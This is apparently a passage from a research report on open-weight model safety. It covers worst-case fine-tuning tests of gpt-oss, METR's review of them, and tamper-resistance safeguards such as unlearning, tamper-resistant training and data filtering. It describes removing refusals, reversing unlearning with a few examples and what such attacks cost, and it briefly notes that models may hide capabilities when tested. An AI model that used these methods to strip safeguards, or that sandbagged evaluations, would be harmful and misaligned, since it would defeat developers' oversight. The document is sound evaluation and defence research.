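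Training on an attacker's secret data is harder to judge. A developer can foresee that a weapons programme might exist and train the model on years of unpublished laboratory results, but it can't measure the effect of data it has never seen. The best it can do is build a substitute dataset with outside specialists, seek help from government agencies, and leave a margin of safety. NIST notes that government agencies can study sensitive risks in classified settings. It would be unreasonable to expect the developer to predict the result precisely. The attacker's data might also account for most of the danger, in which case the released model would have contributed little.

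Developers can foresee that people will merge their models with others, but often not which models they will combine. 10a Labs reports that modifiers blend uncensored models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. Simple merging requires models with the same internal structure, but even 100 compatible models would make 4,950 possible pairs, each of which could be blended in different proportions. A developer could reasonably test a few merges with the strongest compatible models available at release, especially its own. It can't test a merge with a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would be difficult to blame the developer for a surprising result from such a merge.

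Training a student model on a released model's outputs is only loosely a modification, because the student may contain none of the original weights. It is still easy to foresee, and DeepSeek itself used R1's outputs to train smaller models built on Llama and Qwen. A modifier who first removes the released model's refusals can produce training examples that the developer would never have allowed. The developer could train a small student on answers from a copy without refusals and check how much dangerous ability carries over. Licence terms might restrain honest companies, but the developer otherwise has little influence. Its responsibility seems weaker the more of the student's ability comes from someone else's model and data.

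Finally, somebody may invent better tools two years after release. A developer that published a model in January 2024 could have predicted that someone would automate a tedious job for which there was obvious demand, even though it couldn't have predicted Heretic specifically. Heretic made a known modification easier. A new training method that drew far more ability out of the same weights would be much harder to anticipate, because it would change what the model can do as well as who can modify it. The developer can allow for both with a margin of safety and a staged release, which gives it time to learn before the weights are public. It can also retest old models as methods improve, although by then it can only warn people. Newer open-weight models may also be more useful to an attacker by then than the old model modified with better tools.

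## Testing a model after worst-case fine-tuning

The most fully documented worst-case fine-tuning test is the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. Until then, developers assessing an open-weight model had usually reported how often it refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) argues that refusal rates describe only the released version, while a determined attacker would use a modified one. The OpenAI researchers instead fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in two domains, tested the resulting versions, and kept them private.

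### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. The attacker also has good software for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they have a reason to download it.

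OpenAI also gave its hypothetical attacker the reinforcement learning system that it uses for its commercial reasoning models. Few real attackers with the same budget would have a system as good.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It retrained gpt-oss to test the first two. It left out AI research because the model was far from dangerous in that area and had already been trained extensively on similar tasks, so a little more training was unlikely to change much.

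For each kind of risk, OpenAI defines a capability threshold called "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach that threshold.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none, and did about as well as before on general science questions. Next, they trained one version for biology, using specialist material and practice questions to answer with a web browser. They trained another for cybersecurity on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reserved the professional-level challenges for testing and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

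### What the retrained model could do

The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with details from OpenAI's model card. At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. The other open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about every stage of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
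| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures that experts had used themselves | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |
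| Professional capture the flag | Breaking into vulnerable programs | Not measured | Three points below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Attacking five simulated networks from start to finish | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

Results on the long-form questions show why it matters which version of a model a developer tests. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored higher than the experts.

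The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge deserves little weight, since the two models were about equally good at this task. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the final version for its model card, and there o3 comes out ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts o3's lead at 1.2 points.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

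Retraining achieved much less in cybersecurity, where the score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. One reason is that gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most of the failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

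An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI counted a professional challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and then estimated what more attempts would achieve with the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α allows for the fact that a model which fails once will often fail the same way again. If p is 10% and the attempts are independent (α = 1), 12 attempts succeed 72% of the time. If α is 0.5, they succeed only 31% of the time. With the values that fitted gpt-oss best, the model would need about 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could afford that when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

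### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain, even after retraining. The researchers also found that on most biology tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the weights, but they don't say what result would have prevented a release.

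In cybersecurity the first conclusion looks well supported, since the retrained model couldn't complete any of the simulated attacks without hints. The margin was smaller in biology. OpenAI relied on the comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High, and gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, o3 was close to the threshold. It had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. So the finding that gpt-oss was below High in biology depended heavily on its difficulty finding errors in laboratory procedures.

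Most of these tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that OpenAI considers likely obstacles, and none involved a novice trying to do laboratory work with the model's help. The tests could overstate the danger, because a person who gets a correct answer may still be unable to act on it. They could also understate the danger if the model is most useful for something they leave out.

### METR's review

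OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before the release. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a retrained version of o4-mini, a hosted model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR reviewed only the method, not the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it.

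The review was also narrow because OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. A recommendation to run six months of laboratory trials with volunteers, for example, would have been out of scope.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned the ProtocolQA test, because the evaluation relied heavily on it. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran it on all the models. It also fine-tuned gpt-oss on material that more closely resembled the test, which made the trial more demanding. Other changes clarified the paper's account of the attacker's resources and identified more clearly which apparent failures were refusals.

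OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and 11 of the 22 from all reviewers. METR's table lists eight of its recommendations as adopted, and METR describes one further urgent item as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on getting the best performance out of the model, but only two of its six on additional tests.

The partly addressed item was the most important. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, including which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. An outsider can therefore check how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether the resulting model came close to counting as High.

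METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its public account. METR says this did not alter its conclusions. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to how the published paper differed from an earlier draft in its treatment of the thresholds.

METR also points out that OpenAI's test did not cover retraining by a group with more resources than the assumed attacker. For example, a biology start-up with such resources might do major retraining of gpt-oss for honest reasons and publish the improved weights, which somebody else could then misuse.

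### Why the result is a lower bound

OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds on what the model can do. The reason applies to any test of this kind. Let M be all the modifications that an attacker could afford, and s(m) the model's score on some dangerous task after modification m. The worst case is the highest score in M. Evaluators have time to try only some of those modifications, a smaller set T, so

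max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over M

Apart from random error, the measured score can fall short of the worst case but can't exceed it, so a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A retrained model that passes a test of a dangerous capability has that capability, but one that fails may do so only because nobody has found the right training yet.

The inequality gives a lower bound only for attackers who could do everything the evaluators did. Many attackers couldn't match OpenAI's training system, and the test may well have overestimated the danger they pose. The bound also applies only to test scores, which may be a poor guide to actual harm.

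How far the measurement falls short depends partly on how much effort the testers make, and the gpt-oss test is most convincing on this point. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, including training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. In biology, letting the model answer many times and taking its most common answer didn't help. These results suggest somewhat more effort of the same kind would not have changed the outcome. But Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. The cybersecurity set, for instance, contained many cryptography puzzles but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The model also used simple tools, and other researchers have got better results from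 systems that split a job among several agents.

A bigger weakness is the narrow range of modifications tested, since OpenAI relied mostly on reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, such as merging it with another model, deleting some of its weights, compressing it or planting a hidden trigger. Researchers have rarely studied these as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering. Even ordinary fine-tuning can give very different results depending on the data and settings, and trying every combination would be impractical. OpenAI itself mentions one promising method it did not try, which is to train the model further on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original data.

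Methods also improve after the test. Someone who downloads gpt-oss in December 2026 can use any method invented since mid-2025 and train the model on answers from much better models.

Newer models may be able to tell when they are being tested and hide what they can do, a difficulty that hardly arose with gpt-oss. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for evaluations that still work on such models. Retraining could help, since it rewards the model for doing the dangerous task well, but it may not always work.

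A developer should leave a larger margin of safety if it tried fewer methods or if scores were still rising when training ended.

### Better estimates of the worst case

Tests that modify the model, called model-tampering evaluations, still give a much better estimate than tests that only send it prompts. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases open-weight models, notes in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* that adversarial fine-tuning can distinguish a capability the model lacks from one that training has only suppressed.

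A leading paper on the approach is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) by Che and colleagues. Casper and colleagues cite it among the evidence that a safeguard can withstand some kinds of tampering and fail against others. A developer whose safeguards hold against a single attack has therefore learned fairly little. It would do better to try several different kinds of attack and report the most successful one.

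Casper and colleagues say that developers can now run a set of such attacks with two toolkits, the Safety Gap Toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues and TamperBench by Hossain and colleagues. Neither covers everything a modifier could do. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether to measure the size of an attack in training steps, data, computing or human effort. Two developers could therefore both report that they had tested for tampering, even if one had used attacks a hundred times larger than the other's.

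Developers could improve this test by reporting a curve instead of a single score. A developer could retrain its model on budgets of $100, $10,000 and $1 million and plot the dangerous capability reached at each. If the curve is flat at the end, the developer has some reason to think that a slightly richer attacker would gain little. If it is still climbing, the measured score is probably well below the worst case. Thinking Machines Lab says that the gpt-oss study leaves it poorly understood how risk depends on an attacker's resources, and it is offering grants to study this. It also wants to know whether cheap training runs can predict the results of expensive ones. If they can, developers could afford to produce the curve. The Singapore Consensus also lists pre-release testing for deliberate harmful retraining as a research priority, so developers can't yet treat it as a routine procedure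 with known error rates.

### Which developers have done it

Very few developers have reported such a test. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. They found a tampering evaluation mentioned only in OpenAI's documentation. They knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also checked the documentation for image and video models chosen because people commonly use them to make deepfakes, and found no mention of it there either. They caution that developers may have run tests without publishing them.

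Thinking Machines Lab has since reported such a test of Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it released on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company made "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity without its safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the company published 16 days after the release, describes this as a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and in cyberattacks.

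The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful capability easier to use, which a comparison of test scores could miss. But it published no scores for the retrained variants, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The company also describes removing refusals, but not further training to raise dangerous skills, as OpenAI carried out. The gpt-oss results suggest that removing refusals alone would reveal part of the worst case in biology but miss whatever specialist training could add. The company says it plans to publish a fuller framework with stop conditions, the results that would halt a release.

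Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta did not fine-tune the model maliciously before testing it, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It compared the model with three existing open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and found that it generally did no better on tests of hacking and biology. On 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, for example, Meta's model solved 10 and gpt-oss solved 11. Meta said it intended to explore malicious fine-tuning tests in future.

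That assumption is hard to defend now that Heretic automates the removal of refusals and anyone can download a modified model. A better argument for Meta is that its model was small and unremarkable at dangerous tasks. But comparing unmodified models doesn't show which would gain the most from retraining. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes answered hacking challenges with general advice instead of attempting them, possibly because of its safety training. If so, gpt-oss's score understated its ability, and the baseline for the comparison was wrong.

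### What governments measured in Kimi K3

Governments can also test models, but so far they have not tested what a model could do after worst-case fine-tuning. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This joint evaluation covers only cybersecurity and does not mention retraining.

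Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's code into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the best models managed in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once somebody gives it a way in. They note that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

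These tests are closer to a worst case than they might seem. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so removing its refusals would probably have added little, as it did with gpt-oss. An attacker might still have raised Kimi K3's score by training it on hacking tasks or giving it better tools. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss and gained almost nothing, but gpt-oss often failed because it was a poor agent. A better agent might learn more from the same training, but this would need to be tested.

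An evaluation without retraining would be much less informative in biology, where a model's refusals can hide nearly everything it knows, as gpt-oss's did on the long-form questions. Governments are well placed to run tests with retraining, because they can employ people who know which weapons information is sensitive. They would need the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, and more time than the week or so between Kimi K3's launch and the institutes' report. Even then, the institutes could only inform Moonshot's decision about publishing the weights, since their report set no condition for doing so.

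### What a test costs

OpenAI has not published the cost of its test, but the study allows a rough estimate. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $5.3 million. The imagined attacker's minimum budget of $1 million would buy 400,000 hours, about a fifth of the original training. OpenAI may have spent less on its own retraining, but a developer that wants to simulate such an attacker faithfully should expect to spend on the order of $1 million.

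Staff may cost nearly as much. The paper has five authors, who thank eight colleagues for help with training, test design, evaluations and outside feedback. If the five authors each worked on it for three months and the eight colleagues for two weeks each, the total would be about a year and a half of one person's work. At $500,000 a year for a specialist, including overheads, that would cost roughly $750,000. These figures are guesses, and they leave out what OpenAI already had, such as its training system and most of its tests.

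Expertise is the hardest part of this testing to obtain. OpenAI used 19 scientists with doctorates to set the expert score for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, along with specialists who wrote the questions. The best biology tests are kept private because published questions soon end up in training data. Newcomers therefore can't download them, and few people are qualified to write replacements.

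A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford a test costing perhaps $2 million, but most university groups could not. For a small model, the test could also cost more than the training did.

A small laboratory can do a cheaper version. Casper and colleagues note that even fine-tuning attacks of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The laboratory can remove its model's refusals with a public toolkit, run public tests of hazardous knowledge on the result, and do the same with the strongest open model of similar size. This takes one or two people a few weeks. If the laboratory's model scores well below the open model, expensive retraining is unlikely to reveal a serious new danger. If it matches or outscores the open model in some dangerous domain, the laboratory needs help before it publishes.

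Some help with this testing exists. Thinking Machines Lab offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its fine-tuning service, for safety research on open-weight models. The credits spare researchers the expense of running a very large model themselves. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's top processors. Specialist groups such as SecureBio can run private biology tests without handing over the questions. A government institute could do the same for several small developers at once and keep a retrained copy of a leading open model as a shared point of comparison.

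The cheap version of the test doesn't account for specialist training. A small model built for biology could be mediocre at general tests and still improve sharply when somebody trains it on the right data. A university group releasing such a model should spend its limited money on testing in that domain, ask outside biologists to design the test, and publish both the score and how much effort went into getting it. A reader who knows that the group spent $5,000 on one method can judge how much further a determined attacker might get.

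## Whether safeguards can be built to survive modification

If a model turns out to be dangerous after retraining, its developer can hold it back, or try to build in a safeguard that retraining doesn't easily remove. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard inside the weights survives deliberate modification, and a price is the most useful way to express it. Write θ for the released weights, a(θ) for the weights after an attack a, and s for the model's score on some dangerous task. If the attacker wants a score of at least s*, the tamper resistance is

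R(θ) = min cost(a), over all attacks a with s(a(θ)) ≥ s*

This is what the cheapest successful attack costs in training steps, data, computing or money.

An attacker who can retrain without limit can defeat any safeguard by replacing the weights with random numbers and training the model from scratch, so removing a safeguard never has to cost more than building an equally capable model. Real attacks cost far less, because the released model can already read, reason and write code, and the attacker only has to restore or add what is missing. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". How much is sufficient depends on the attacker. A cost of $10,000 would stop most hobbyists, but not the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who could spend at least $1 million.

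Developers can try to make harmful modification harder by training the model against a simulated attacker, deleting hazardous knowledge it has learned, or keeping that knowledge out of its training data.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on a model while training it. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy does on such text. The developer then works out which small change to the original weights would have made the attack less successful, applies that change, and discards the copy. This process is repeated many times, while the original is also trained on ordinary text to keep it useful.

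In its general form, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

L_keep(θ) − λ · L_harm(A(θ))

L is a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. L_keep is the loss on ordinary text, and L_harm is the loss on hazardous text. A(θ) is the weights an attacker reaches by starting from the developer's weights θ and taking k training steps to lower L_harm. The objective has two levels because the attacker's optimization problem is nested inside the developer's. The developer wants a θ from which L_harm will still be high after the attacker's k steps. λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

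Henderson and colleagues proposed an early safeguard of this kind in 2023, called "self-destructing models". Tamirisa and colleagues followed in 2024 with TAR, a method for large language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison of defences as too expensive and delicate. The paper cited two outside evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

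One likely weakness is the number k. The developer has to run a complete simulated attack for every update, so the attacks must be short. A real attacker can train for longer, choose a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), or use a method the developer never simulated. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest using a wider variety. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is related work that focuses on larger simulated attacks.

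### Deleting what a model has learned

Unlearning methods are meant to remove hazardous knowledge that a model already has. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text toward a random direction while keeping its activity on other text the same. Another, called circuit breaking, trains small add-ons that reroute the activity on hazardous text so that it no longer resembles the original activity.

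These methods can look very effective until someone trains the model again. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly stopped working. Those articles can hardly have taught the models specialist answers about biological threats, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. An attacker facing such a safeguard doesn't need hazardous data. Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put the number needed to reverse unlearning at fewer than 100.

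Outside researchers have repeatedly found defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. This gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples a step, 5,000 examples is only about 310 steps. Still, many defences failed within dozens of steps, including some designed specifically to resist tampering. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

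The inventors of a safeguard tend to overestimate how well it resists modification because, like OpenAI's testers, they can try only some of the possible attacks. A safeguard that survives fine-tuning at one learning rate, for example, may fail at another.

Researchers have also tested defences in ways that are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which studies differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. The benchmark applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A shared set of attacks makes it harder for the developers of a defence to choose attacks that make it look strong.

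### Deep Ignorance

Data filtering keeps knowledge out of a model from the start, so developers don't have to delete it later. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published what is still the most thorough public test of this approach for language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design but differed in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data. The study used scientific material related to biological threats as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

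The filter has two stages. First, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 relevant scientific documents, and searched the training data for those terms. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks. Second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples scored how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

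O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier sparingly. For one model, they filtered all the training data with the list of terms alone, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main data and 9.36% from a final phase that contained more science and instructional text. For another, they used the list alone on the main data and applied the classifier only in the final phase, where it cut the share removed to 4.96%. The list removed many harmless documents because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing harmful material.

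The researchers measured the filtered models' remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they made two harder versions. One kept 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In the other, the model judged each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

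The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of scientific text they had filtered out. Each run covered 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their resistance as more than ten times that of the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which had undone circuit breaking, restored none of the missing knowledge.

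The study found no loss of performance on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. That is a strong result, but standard tests may miss the effects of removing one in twelve training documents. The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and they did not turn any of the models into a chatbot or an agent.

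The safeguard failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this and made the model harder to attack in other ways. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

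How serious this failure is depends on how much the model helps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But a novice may not know which papers matter or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues note that experts are better than other people at searching the web for answers in their field. The same may be true of models, so filtering could still make a model with a search tool less useful to an attacker. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

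O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information about biological threats, rather than only keeping it ignorant of them. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What the attack costs

Filtering training data is now well regarded as a safeguard. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that removing harmful examples from the data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also affect beneficial abilities. They call how well technical safeguards for open-weight models work in the real world a key gap in the evidence. The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats data curation as currently the hardest safeguard to remove, and says attempts at tamper-resistant unlearning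 have broadly struggled. Tse and colleagues call filtering "one of the most durable defenses currently available".

These judgements are less independent than they look. The tenfold comparison in the Consensus appears to come from the study by O'Brien and colleagues, which it cites. Casper, one of that study's two lead authors, was also a lead writer of the Consensus.

"Most durable" is also a relative claim, and the absolute price of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens therefore takes

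6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. Renting the chip at $5 an hour would cost about $43.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take this to be the total for all four attack runs, and estimate that a single run adjusting all the weights would take about ten chip-hours and cost $50. If each run took 17 hours instead, it would cost $170.

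Maiwald and colleagues also say that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The experiment did not show this. O'Brien and colleagues tried nothing more expensive than a $50 attack, which the filtered models largely withstood, so the price of a complete reversal is unknown. Still, a determined attacker could easily afford to spend more. Ten times as much training would cost only about $500, and so would the same attack on a model ten times larger, if it needed no more text.

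O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training in their attacks is not very large in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable training data. Building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and those cover fairly harmless material. Collecting hazardous text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Nobody has established how good the data must be for the attack to work, so its cost is a guess, but it is probably much higher than the cost of computing.

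Maiwald and colleagues found in October 2026 that filtering training data offers much less protection when the filtered data are freely available. They studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from words. Biologists use these models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers of open biological models, including those of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already leave certain viral sequences out of the training data.

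Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap widened with model size, but it barely affected predictions for other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which are public. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 chip-hours, which cost $47 to $79. These scores measure general skill with viral proteins, and it is unknown how they relate to actual danger.

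More encouragingly, when the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models' performance fell mostly on those families. This suggests that a model needs data from a family to become good at predicting its proteins. Restricting access to the most sensitive data might therefore protect a filtered model better than filtering alone.

Filtering also hinders less skilled attackers, a benefit that the price of fine-tuning doesn't measure. Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker little with a subject the model never learned. The attacker has to find data and train the model on it, which excludes many people who could run a single command, at least until someone more capable publishes the retrained model.

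### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that for gpt-oss, the company reused the hazardous-content filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but was trained without these cuts. After the researchers trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

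The simplest explanation for the different results is how much material remained. If a fact appears in 20 documents and the developer deletes half of the dataset at random, about ten of those documents will usually remain, and the chance that all 20 disappear is about one in a million. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, and threw out many harmless ones to do so. OpenAI's filters for hazardous content may have been stricter than its halving of the biology datasets, but it hasn't published enough detail to tell.

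The tests also differed. WMDP-Bio mostly tests knowledge of specific facts, which a model can't easily infer if they weren't in its training data. OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where a strong reasoning model can get further with general knowledge of biology. gpt-oss is also far larger and more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it may have inferred more from the data left after filtering.

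OpenAI's comparison is also weaker evidence, because it compared two separate products that may have differed in many other ways. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without filtering, so they could attribute the difference to the filter. OpenAI's comparison also provides little evidence about tamper resistance, because it measured the knowledge gpt-oss retained, not how hard it would be to train the filtered material back in. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result could even be mildly reassuring, because if halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back.

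Casper and colleagues take the two studies as evidence that filtering can work, but that its success depends on how the developer does it. A developer that says it filtered hazardous data therefore tells readers little unless it also reports how much it removed and what the model could still do afterwards.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Newer methods combine filtering with some ideas from unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could use the removed documents to train the model against the unwanted knowledge while it learns everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the most medical 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted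 the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of these documents.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For every model they used the learning rate and schedule that reached this point fastest, to avoid settings that make a safeguard look stronger than it is, a problem that has undermined other studies. The table shows how many tokens the fine-tuning took.

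| Defence | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

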